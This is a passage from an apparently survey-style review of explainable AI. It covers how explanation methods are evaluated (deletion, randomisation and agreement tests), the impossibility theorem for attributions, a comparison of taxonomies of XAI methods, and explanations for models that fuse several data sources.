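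In images, deletion means covering patches. A network may never have seen a photograph with grey squares on it, so its output may fall because the picture is strange, not because the patch was important. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replace each patch with a blurred copy to keep the picture more natural. Hooker and colleagues instead retrain the model with and without the features that an explanation ranks highest. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object to retraining because people often need explanations of models they can't access. Retraining also produces a different model, which may rely on a correlated feature and so make the removed one look unimportant.

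Deletion tests have another limit when the aim is to learn about the world through the model. Suppose a program estimates people's weight by subtracting the weight of their coats from the reading on a scale. Coat weight may have no statistical connection with body weight, but deleting it changes the estimate. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give importance to suppressors, along with the deletion test for images known as pixel flipping. Marking coat weight as important is useful to someone who wants to know what the program uses, but it would mislead someone looking for traits associated with body weight, and the deletion test would not reveal the problem.

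### Agreement between surrogate and model

The usual test of a surrogate is how closely its outputs match the model's. The best additive surrogate for the loan score, −0.5 + 3A + 2B, gives −0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5 where the model gives 0, 1, 2 and 5. Its average squared error is 0.25, and the variance of the model's scores is 3.5, so the surrogate accounts for 1 − 0.25/3.5, or about 93%, of the variation.

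The result changes if we compare decisions instead of scores. If the bank lends to applicants who score at least 2, the surrogate matches every decision. If it lends only to those who score 5, the surrogate rejects everyone and still matches the decision in three of four cases. At a bank that approves 5% of applicants, a surrogate that always predicts rejection would reach 95% agreement and explain nothing about who gets a loan. Reports should therefore give agreement separately for each outcome and compare it with the agreement reached by always predicting the most common outcome. Even perfect agreement shows only that the surrogate and the original model give the same outputs.

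### Randomisation tests

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the network's weights with random values, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

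Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation maps change when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps from random weights as from trained ones, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps were also strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model. A clear outline of a bird can therefore look like a good explanation of why a network recognised the bird, even if the network has learned nothing.

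The bird remained visible in the integrated gradients maps after the researchers randomized many layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the input. But the signs of the maps' values changed, so the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost at once when the researchers included signs. The maps stayed similar when they ignored signs.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned what failure in these tests means. They pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so maps from trained and random networks could both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Maps from the trained network highlighted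 the relevant object, while maps from a random network highlighted both. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks. They still accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder and colleagues found a more serious problem. Random noise does extremely well on the test because two unrelated noise patterns hardly resemble each other. The original study measured similarity with SSIM, which includes the covariance of the two maps, and this covariance is zero for independent noise. Gradient maps of deep networks are often noisy, so they have an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

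An accurate explanation may also stay the same after part of a model is randomised. Suppose the first stage of a bank's system deletes applicants' names and the second calculates a score. Scrambling the second stage cannot make names affect the score, so an accurate method gives them zero importance before and after. Similarly, if a network's lower layers discard the surface of a lake in an image, randomising the upper layers won't make it affect the output. In an occlusion test, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients, though it ranked below both in the randomisation test.

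Researchers still use randomisation tests in 2026, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats randomisation as a complementary check. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces SSIM with rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because independent noise also has a rank correlation of about zero. The test remains useful for finding methods that ignore the model, provided that researchers retest any method that fails on a different task, but it cannot rank the methods that pass.

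### When methods disagree

Deletion and randomisation tests matter because different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said methods disagreed if they named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the numbers were not directly comparable. By these criteria, "4 and 3" and "3 and 2" are the same explanation of the loan score.

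Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. For example, one method might list income, record and age as the top three features, while another lists record, income and debt. Their feature agreement is two thirds because they share two features, but their rank agreement is zero because no feature has the same position in both lists. Other measures account for signs or compare the order of features the user selects.

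The researchers applied six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, to models trained on tabular data, news texts and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Agreement on the top five features was higher, but the data had only seven features, so two random selections of five would share 71% on average. For the news texts, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored large patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and a smoothed gradient method, which scored single pixels.

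In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and academic researchers conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they treat interactions and how they replace absent features. Both choices affect attributions for the loan score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct until someone specifies these choices. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) reports that settings within one method can also cause disagreement, and warns that methods may agree and all be wrong. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the methods share an assumption, such as the same poor baseline.

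Explanations can also differ between models when the explanation method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. For a person in census data, a logistic regression might rank sex among its top three features when a tree ensemble did not, so an auditor could flag only one of the models. In *Signal or noise?*, networks that classified heart recordings had only moderately similar explanations, with a correlation of 0.52, when researchers retrained them from different random starting points. An explanation of one model is therefore poor evidence about the subject being modeled, such as a disease or the loan market. The explanations may still be correct, because models with similar accuracy may use different features.

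### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a popular class of methods cannot reliably answer some common questions about a model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

The theorem applies to attributions that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. In a complete attribution, the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. An attribution is linear if, when the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function and baseline.

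The problem arises even in a model with a single feature. Two banks score applicants by income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero, which both banks score as zero.

| Income | Score at bank 1 | Score at bank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £20,000 | 2 | 4 |
| £30,000 | 3 | 3 |
| £40,000 | 4 | 2 |

The scores change in straight lines between these points. For an applicant who earns £30,000, any complete method must give income 3 points at both banks. Earning more would raise her score at the first bank and lower it at the second, but she can't tell from the attribution which bank she is dealing with.

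Let p be the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models that behave in one way near the applicant, and q the lowest chance among those that behave in the other way. For anyone who looks only at the attribution, the theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution offers no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range she is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks. The loan score with two yes-or-no features does not meet the first assumption, but anyone can check its four cases directly.

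The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still do better on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing for both kinds of question. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method performed at about chance level on images.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* overstates the theorem when it says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Gradients correctly answer questions about sufficiently small changes, and most methods work for linear models. Someone who knows more about the data or the training procedure may also be able to rule out the troublesome models. An attribution can also still be correct about what it is defined to measure. For example, the attribution of 3 points correctly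 gives how far both banks' scores lie above the baseline.

It also does not rule out testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. An applicant who wants to know the effect of earning £1,000 more can ask the bank to run the model with that higher income.

### Satisfaction, trust, understanding and decisions

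An accurate explanation may still fail to help its recipient. Zhang and colleagues summarise schemes that distinguish between people's satisfaction with an explanation, their mental model of the system and their performance. One scheme also separates relying on a system (trust) from relying on it when that is warranted (appropriate trust).

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving another. Justifications raised satisfaction in the share-price experiment without clearly improving judgement, and the people who best predicted the apartment model's output were no better at correcting its mistakes.

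Trust can rise without any improvement in decisions. In an invented example, a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right in 80 cases. Working alone, she would get 70 right. Because the decisions are yes-or-no, she is right whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation.

| What she sees | Correct recommendations she follows (of 80) | Wrong recommendations she follows (of 20) | Total she follows | Right decisions |
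|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68 | 10 | 78 | 78 |
| An explanation that makes everything more convincing | 76 | 18 | 94 | 78 |
| An explanation that reveals which recommendations are sound | 76 | 10 | 86 | 86 |

People would probably give a convincing explanation high scores on a trust questionnaire even if it improved nothing. To judge whether people rely on a model appropriately, researchers have to include cases where the model is wrong and report the results for those cases separately.

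With only the recommendation, the officer does better than she would alone but worse than the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern on average when they pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39). The losses occurred in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. When people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the combination did better than either.

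Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to how well people and the AI performed together. This doesn't show that explanations never help, because the comparison is mostly between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and systems. It also groups together explanations of very different quality, so the effects of useful and misleading ones could cancel out. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, before today's language models. A trial that randomly assigns explanations within one task gives more direct evidence about that task. In the study of clinicians who received biased advice, explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

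### Whether one metric could cover everything

A single score would make methods easier to compare, but each test can reward an explanation that fails another.

| Test | Concept it measures | How a poor explanation can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Faithfulness to the effects of removing features | The altered inputs are so unnatural that the model behaves differently |
| Surrogate agreement | Faithfulness to the model's outputs | It always gives the most common answer |
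| Randomisation | Dependence on what the model learned, which faithfulness requires | It is random noise |
| Choosing the better explanation | Plausibility | It is fluent but false |
| Questionnaires | Satisfaction or trust | It reassures people without informing them |
| Predicting the model's output | Understanding | People memorise the cases |
| Decisions with and without explanations | Usefulness for a particular task | It persuades people to follow a model that happens to be accurate |

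Choosing a test that fits the explanation's purpose is more sensible than averaging the results of different tests, because in an average a high satisfaction score could make up for a false account of the model. An engineer looking for a fault needs a faithful explanation and may not care whether customers like it. A hospital needs evidence about diagnoses, which a faithful explanation would not provide if doctors misread it.

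Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that researchers would eventually learn which easy-to-run measures predict success in which real tasks. A bank could then use a deletion test instead of a study of its loan officers, but only after other studies had shown that explanations that do well on the deletion test also do well with loan officers.

None of the tests in the table measures justification. To assess it, someone must compare the decision itself with the evidence, as doctors would for the pneumonia model.

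## How the taxonomies compare

A taxonomy of explanation methods can succeed or fail, just as the methods can. A good one should meet four conditions:

- Each division uses a single criterion.
- No method belongs to two classes of the same division.
- Every method belongs somewhere.
- The classes help people choose a method.

Dividing explanations into "local" and "visual" mixes what an explanation covers with how it is presented. The classes overlap, because a heatmap of one photograph is both local and visual. They also leave gaps, because a list of rules for a whole model is neither. Adding an "other" class would include the list but wouldn't help anyone find it.

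*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) adopts Nickerson and colleagues' definition of a taxonomy, which includes similar conditions. Under this definition, a taxonomy is a set of dimensions, and every item has exactly one characteristic in each. The developer starts by stating a central purpose, from which all the dimensions must follow. The 2025 paper classifies 26 visualisations from 20 software tools by how they convey each feature's impact on a single prediction. It excludes global explanations, purely textual explanations, and explanations of image or text models. Giving every item exactly one place is much easier within this narrow scope than across the whole field.

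### Four ways to build a taxonomy

In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Nearly all separate interpretable models from post-hoc methods, model-agnostic methods from model-specific ones, and local explanations from global ones. Beyond that, Speith found four approaches.

| Approach | How it sorts methods | Whom it suits | Main weakness |
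|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | By how they extract information, such as altering inputs or using a model's structure | People developing new methods | Does not show what the user gets |
| Result-based | By what they produce: feature importance, surrogate models or examples | People choosing a method for an application | Does not show how the result came about |
| Conceptual | Along separate dimensions, such as stage and scope | People who want a solid overview of the field | The core dimensions are technical and say little about what helps people understand |
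| Mixed | By stage and applicability, then by a mixture of other criteria | Newcomers | Presents overlapping classes as alternatives |

The first taxonomy by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues is mixed. Speith recommends this approach to newcomers because it combines the most important distinctions and the papers that use it cover many methods. He also advises caution, because a method such as LIME could belong to all four of the classes these papers typically put side by side: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Newcomers are the readers least likely to notice this overlap, which weakens the case for recommending the approach to them.

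*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) objected that an earlier scheme listed types of explanation alongside methods of producing them. The survey's own taxonomy puts an explanation's format and scope on separate dimensions.

Speith also compared where different papers put the same method. Some papers use different names for the same category. LIME, for example, appears under "surrogate models" in one paper and "explanation by simplification" in another. Other differences come from the choice of criterion. One paper classifies counterfactuals as local explanations and another as example-based, and both are correct.

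The disagreement over integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, another method for scoring features in neural networks, is harder to excuse. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based, meaning that it alters inputs, and integrated gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller class integrated gradients as perturbation-based and put DeepLIFT among the methods that use a model's structure. Both papers sort methods by how they work, so a difference in purpose cannot explain the disagreement. The classes overlap, and each method fits both of the classes it was given. Integrated gradients calculates gradients at a series of altered inputs, and DeepLIFT compares the activations inside a network with those for a reference input.

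### A survey of surveys

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Gesina Schwalbe and Bettina Finzel, tries to merge the existing schemes. Schwalbe and Finzel searched Google Scholar for combinations of terms such as "XAI", "taxonomy" and "toolbox". For each search they scanned the titles of the first 300 results, read the abstracts of promising works, and followed their references to further surveys. They then repeated the process for general surveys, which may use a taxonomy without proposing one. They excluded works that were too specific, and some that were very short or rarely cited.

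Schwalbe and Finzel selected more than 70 surveys published up to the beginning of 2021, collected the terms they use to describe explanation methods, and merged the synonyms. For example, they put "model-agnostic", "pedagogical" and "black-box" into one category. There was good reason to combine the earlier collections, because even the most detailed ones each contained distinctions that the others lacked.

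The resulting structure follows the steps of building an explanation system:

1. **Problem definition:** the task, the type of data, and how interpretable the model already is.
2. **Explanator:** the component that provides the explanation, described by its input, its output, its interaction with the user and any mathematical constraints on it.
3. **Metrics:** ways to evaluate the result, grouped by the three levels of Doshi-Velez and Kim.

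Every explanation system has a task, an explanator and some way to evaluate it, so these three parts do not divide methods into classes. The structure is more like a long questionnaire, which lets Schwalbe and Finzel describe a method by several properties at once but takes a lot of work to answer. They classified more than 50 methods by seven criteria, and at least one pair of entries looks wrong. Their text describes partial dependence plots, which average a model's predictions over a whole dataset, as global and a variant for individual cases as local, but their table marks only the variant as global.

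Schwalbe and Finzel call the taxonomy complete for the literature they reviewed, but acknowledge that their search terms and the field's current interests bias the selection. Their citation rule also favours distinctions that are already popular.

### Seven methods in three schemes

The next table places seven kinds of explanation in three of the schemes. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a scheme's definitions rather than stated in its paper. "Two" means a method fits two classes that the scheme presents as alternatives.

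| | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues | Schwalbe and Finzel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small linear model | Two: transparent; post-hoc, for lay readers | None | Two: interpretable model; explanator |
| LIME | Two: simplification; local explanation | Processing, as a proxy model | Two: feature importance; contrastive |
| SHAP | Feature relevance | Two*: proxy model; salience map | Two: feature importance; contrastive |
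| Integrated gradients | Feature relevance | Processing, as a salience map | Feature importance |
| Counterfactual | Two: feature relevance; example* | Processing*, but no subclass | Counterfactual; two* for access to the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | None* | Two*: representation vectors; disentangled representations | Inner representation, as concept vectors* |
| Written reasoning | Text explanation*, a poor fit | Generated explanation* | Self-explaining model*, but no output type |

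LIME belongs to two classes in the scheme by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues because the scheme mixes scope with form. SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals also explain single predictions, so they should count as local explanations.

The linear model has two places in their scheme for a different reason. Its class depends on the audience as well as the model, because lay readers may need help with a model that experts find transparent. In Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme, the two places are two roles: a linear model can be the model that needs explaining, or it can explain another model, as the surrogate in LIME does. Gilpin and colleagues don't classify the linear model because their scheme covers deep networks.

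Gilpin and colleagues' processing class also has gaps. Its methods either imitate the network or highlight the parts of the input that matter. Kernel SHAP fits both descriptions, since it builds a surrogate, as LIME does, but users read the result as highlighted features. A counterfactual explains why an input led to an output, which is the question that defines the class, but it doesn't imitate the network or highlight anything. They could solve this by adding a subclass.

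Schwalbe and Finzel label LIME and SHAP "contrastive" as well as "feature importance" in their table. They define a contrastive explanation as one that shows how the input would have to change to give a different output, which a list of weights does not do directly. They discuss both methods only under feature importance in the text, so the second label is probably a mistake. Counterfactuals are difficult to classify by access to the model, because an applicant could get the same counterfactual from a program that uses gradients and from one that doesn't. This dimension therefore classifies the software rather than the explanation.

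Sparse autoencoders and written reasoning became important after all three schemes appeared. None of the six kinds of post-hoc explanation in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' first taxonomy fits a sparse autoencoder. "Simplification" comes closest because it includes concept activation vectors, but an autoencoder turns a layer's activations into a longer list of features. Two of Gilpin and colleagues' classes are plausible. "Representation vectors" fits because the features are directions in a layer, and "disentangled representations" fits because those also aim to separate mixed factors. The first is the better choice because the second is for networks designed to be easier to explain. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy can classify the autoencoder, and it includes a "hybrid" category for methods that need a model's intermediate outputs but not its full architecture.

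Written reasoning is text, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat as a post-hoc explanation, but a language model writes its reasoning before the answer. Gilpin and colleagues likewise describe explanations generated after the decision. Schwalbe and Finzel recognise models that explain themselves in words, but their list of output types has no entry for ordinary prose. Their table classifies one such system, which writes sentences about images, under "rules" and "feature importance", although it doesn't produce rules.

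Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme handles written reasoning best because its dimensions are separate. It can record that the reasoning comes from a self-explaining model even though the entry for output type is wrong. In a tree, an error near the top puts the method in the wrong branch.

The schemes also differ in how much they help people choose an explanation method. Suppose a bank wants to tell refused applicants what they could change. With Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme, it can look up "counterfactual" as an output type and then check how much access to the model each method needs. With the scheme by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, it would have to look under feature relevance, among methods that don't show applicants what to change.

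Gilpin and colleagues also suggest tests for each class in their taxonomy. For networks that produce their own explanations, they recommend human evaluation and checking whether the explanations reveal known biases. The second test resembles the experiments in which researchers planted hints in questions for language models. It is therefore useful for testing written reasoning, although they had older systems in mind when they proposed it.

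### Attempts at repair

Speith proposes three remedies. One is a combined taxonomy, which adds dimensions for functioning, result and output format to the conceptual approach. It avoids the main fault of mixed taxonomies because "local" and "visual" are no longer alternatives to each other. Speith allows several answers in many dimensions, since a method like LIME produces both a surrogate and feature importance. This breaks Nickerson and colleagues' rule of exactly one characteristic per dimension, but it is a sensible concession because people looking for either result will find LIME.

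A greater problem is that the combined taxonomy has too many combinations for anyone to survey the field by reading through them. It has two scopes, four kinds of functioning, three results and seven output formats. A method can also be ante-hoc (interpretable from the start), post-hoc and model-agnostic, or post-hoc and model-specific. Even if each method has only one value per dimension, that makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 7 × 3 = 504 combinations, many of them empty.

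His second remedy, a searchable database of classified methods, would deal with the size by letting users filter by the dimensions they care about. The fact sheets Sokol and Flach had already designed, which describe a method by more than 30 properties, could supply the entries. But people would still have to classify each method, and they would face the same disputes that arise over taxonomies. The database should at least record who made each classification and why.

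The third remedy is a decision tree of questions that lead to a suitable method. Its first question might be whether the system already exists or the developer can still design it to be interpretable. A method that serves several purposes can appear at the end of several branches. Speith suggests separate trees for different fields, so that a tree for life-and-death decisions could leave out unsuitable methods. This remedy is the most useful one for someone who has to choose a method, but whoever writes the tree has already made many of the choices.

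Speith also considers adding an explanation's fidelity to the model as a dimension. He thinks model-specific methods are generally more faithful because they use the model's internals. But guided backpropagation, which also uses them, gave nearly the same maps for trained networks and networks with random weights. Measured fidelity also depends on the test, so giving each method a single label would hide disagreements between tests.

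More recent taxonomies fix some of these faults and repeat others. Innani and colleagues classify methods for pathology on three independent axes: stage, type and scope. Most methods in that field are post-hoc, model-specific and local, so the axes do little to narrow a pathologist's choice. They therefore add five families of methods and recommendations based on five clinical questions. The families again overlap. Innani and colleagues group attention with the methods that work backwards from the output "for organisational convenience", although a network computes attention in its forward pass. They also separate SHAP from LIME, because they define one family by the features it scores and another by how it alters the input.

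*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Speith's complaint about misleading names and, in response, offers a graph that readers can navigate according to their research needs. It divides post-hoc methods into example-based and feature-based. Counterfactuals are classed as example-based, which suits them better than feature relevance does. However, the example-based class also includes rules that hold for a limited range of cases, even though rules are not examples.

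*GFGE* (2026) finds a different gap. Existing categories help people compare techniques but do not require a single record linking the evidence behind an explanation, what the analyst did with that evidence, and the person who receives the explanation. For a loan score, such a record might list the model's outputs for four kinds of applicant, the Shapley formula and its baseline, and the applicant who was told "income 3, record 2". The record would make one explanation easier to check, but it would not replace a taxonomy, because the bank has to choose a method before it has anything to record.

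### Whether disagreement is a defect

The argument for a common standard is that disagreement between taxonomies causes practical problems. Speith argues that inconsistent taxonomies confuse newcomers and hold up the interdisciplinary work that explainable AI needs if it is to help prevent discrimination or assign responsibility. Innani and colleagues report that ambiguous terms interfere with efforts to define what evidence of explainability regulators should accept. They compare the problem to that of "validation", a word whose different meanings in machine learning, clinical practice and regulation have had documented effects on bringing AI into clinics.

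The opposing view is that people with different purposes need different divisions. A pharmacologist may sort drugs by how they act and a nurse by what they treat, and neither is wrong. Likewise, a developer may want to know that two methods both use gradients, but this doesn't interest a loan applicant. Speith leans towards this view. He says that taxonomies with such discrepancies would fail as strict ontologies, but he prefers a more lenient standard. This is in line with explanatory pluralism, the position in philosophy of science that several kinds of explanation can be legitimate.

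Taxonomies with different purposes can reasonably use different criteria, but they should give the same answer when they apply the same criterion. A developer and an applicant can sort methods differently and still agree on whether a method needs access to a model's gradients. The reversed classifications of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are therefore a defect, while the two classifications of counterfactuals are not. Researchers could remove much of the confusion by agreeing on what each criterion means, without agreeing on a single taxonomy.

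Formal standards could help with this, but a standard can require explainability without settling how to classify methods. Schwalbe and Finzel mention two documents for road vehicles. The functional safety standard ISO 26262 requires software components in safety-critical systems to be accessible, and the draft ISO/TR 4804 explicitly requires explainability for machine learning components. A carmaker complying with these still has to decide whether its engineers, its drivers or an accident investigator should understand the component, and each might need a different kind of explanation.

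Taxonomies are easier to agree on when their scope is narrower. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers only methods that divide a single prediction among its features. It describes four families of these methods in one mathematical notation, lists which axioms each method satisfies, and provides a checklist of what researchers should report. Two researchers could both fill in the checklist for the same explanation even if they disagreed about which family SHAP belongs to.

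## Explaining models that combine data sources

Most explanation methods treat a model's input as a single list of features, but some models combine information from several sources, which is called data fusion. A bank, for example, might score an applicant using its own account records, a credit agency's file and payment data from the applicant's phone company. An explanation may have to show which source mattered and whether another could have replaced it, sometimes without revealing data that a source's owner must keep private.

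### Fusion of data, models and knowledge

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a system can combine its sources.

| Level | What the system combines | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw data | A program merges the three files into one record, and one model scores it |
| Model | Models trained on different parts of the data | Each file has its own model, and the bank combines their outputs |
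| Knowledge | Rules or other structured knowledge | Rules drawn from each file go into one rulebook |

When data sources are merged before the model runs, an explanation of the model can miss errors in the data. Suppose the bank's records list an applicant's income as £30,000, the agency's file lists £50,000, and a program averages them. An explanation can correctly report that an income of £40,000 added two points, but it won't show that the sources disagreed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that classical fusion of this kind has little to do with explainability because it doesn't involve the model. That is true of the model's explanation, but an applicant who wants to correct her file also needs an account of the merging step.

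Deep networks combine data sources within the model instead of in a separate step. Their early layers learn features from the raw inputs while the whole network trains on the task. Methods that explain the network can therefore also show how it relates one source to another. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hope this will help developers find further sources worth adding.

At the model level, combining transparent models can produce an opaque one. A decision tree with four possible outcomes is easy to read, but three such trees can produce 4³ = 64 combinations of outcomes, and ten can produce more than a million. Readability also depends on how the models are combined. The average of the linear scores 2A + B and 4A + 3B is 3A + 2B, which is as readable as either score.

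Rules stay readable when a system merges them, but they may conflict. If one source has the rule "approve applicants with a steady income" and another has "refuse applicants with a missed payment", the rulebook needs a third rule for applicants who meet both conditions, and that rule is the most important part of the explanation in their cases. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggest that explanation methods could also extract knowledge from trained models for use in fusion. Any errors in the extracted knowledge would carry over into the combined system. The rules that Barakat and Diederich extracted from a heart disease model disagreed with it on 12% of patients.

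### Federated and multiview learning

In federated learning, several organisations or devices, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains on its own records and sends encrypted updates, such as gradients, to a central server, which combines them into one model. A similar arrangement, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call Big Data fusion, splits a large dataset among many machines to share the work, so the data need not stay with its owners. In federated learning, nobody holds the full training set, which makes it harder to trace a prediction to the cases behind it.

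Multiview learning takes several descriptions of the same object, such as a patient's scan and blood tests, and trains a model on each. It optimises the models jointly, often by rewarding agreement between their predictions. This helps when few cases have labels, but it weakens an explanation that cites agreement as evidence. A doctor who learns that the scan model and the blood model both predict disease may treat the two predictions as independent evidence, although training pushed the models to agree.

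### When equal contributions hide opposite cases

Shapley values can divide credit among sources as they do among features. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) treats each modality (a type of input, such as text, images or sound) as a player. It notes that researchers usually measure the value of a set of modalities by how well the model predicts with that set.

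Suppose a system has a camera, A, and a microphone, B. Let v be the gain in accuracy over guessing, scaled so that perfect accuracy gives v = 1. One task is to tell whether a violin or a drum is playing, and either source is enough. Another is to tell whether the sound matches the picture, and neither source helps on its own.

| Task | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Shapley value of each source | Interaction |
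|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the instrument | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Match sound to picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +1 |

In the naming task, a source adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. In the matching task it adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. The average is ½ both times. But if the microphone breaks, the system loses nothing in the naming task and everything in the matching task. The interaction separates the two cases:

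v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

A negative result means that the sources overlap, while a positive result means that their combined gain exceeds the sum of their separate gains. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a second sensor should consider this number as well as the Shapley values.

*Lluna* (2026) reports both for a model that can work with any subset of its modalities. The leading source was audio on one dataset, text on three, vision on another and clinical inputs on the Alzheimer's dataset ADNI. *Lluna* stresses that these figures describe how one fixed model uses its inputs, not what would happen if developers retrained it without a source. In the naming task, if a model had learned to rely only on the camera, the microphone would have a value of 0, even though a retrained model could do the task by sound alone.

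### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

An interaction of zero is still ambiguous. Suppose v now measures information about the answers in bits, where one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and a system has to answer two such questions. In one version, the camera settles the first question and the microphone settles the second. In another, either source alone settles the first question, but the second requires both. In both versions, each source alone provides one bit and the pair provides two, so the Shapley values are 1 and 1 and the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

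Partial information decomposition (PID) was designed to tell such cases apart. It divides the information that two sources provide about a target into redundancy R, which either source can supply, uniqueness U₁ and U₂, which only one source can supply, and synergy S, which appears only when the sources are combined. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) gives the equations that link them:

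information from both sources = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

information from source 1 = R + U₁

information from source 2 = R + U₂

Subtracting the last two lines from the first leaves S − R, so the interaction measures synergy minus redundancy. In the example, the version with separate questions has U₁ = U₂ = 1, and the other has R = S = 1, so synergy and redundancy cancel out.

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so PID needs a further definition. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses one by Bertschinger and colleagues. It compares the real data with every hypothetical dataset that preserves each source's own relationship with the target but may pair the sources differently. Synergy is the information that the sources together provide about the target in the real data, minus the least they provide in any of these datasets.

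Two attributes can carry redundant information about a target even when they are unrelated. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady income, half have a clean record, and the two are independent. The target is whether an applicant has both. Liang and colleagues give the values for this case as 0.31 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information. The redundancy arises because the absence of either attribute is enough to show that the answer is no, not because the attributes record the same fact.

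PID also depends on how the analyst describes the sources. Liang and colleagues generated points on a plane and recorded each position either by two coordinates or by a distance and an angle. The total information was the same, but it was divided differently, and the redundancy disappeared when they used distance and angle. The analyst therefore has to choose a description before calculating PID, just as they have to choose a baseline before calculating Shapley values.

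Liang and colleagues then estimated PID for real datasets. The table gives four of them, in bits.

| Dataset | Task | Redundancy | Unique to source 1 | Unique to source 2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | Answer questions about photographs | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about generated scenes | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 |
| MUStARD | Detect sarcasm | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
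| MIMIC | Predict medical outcomes | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 |

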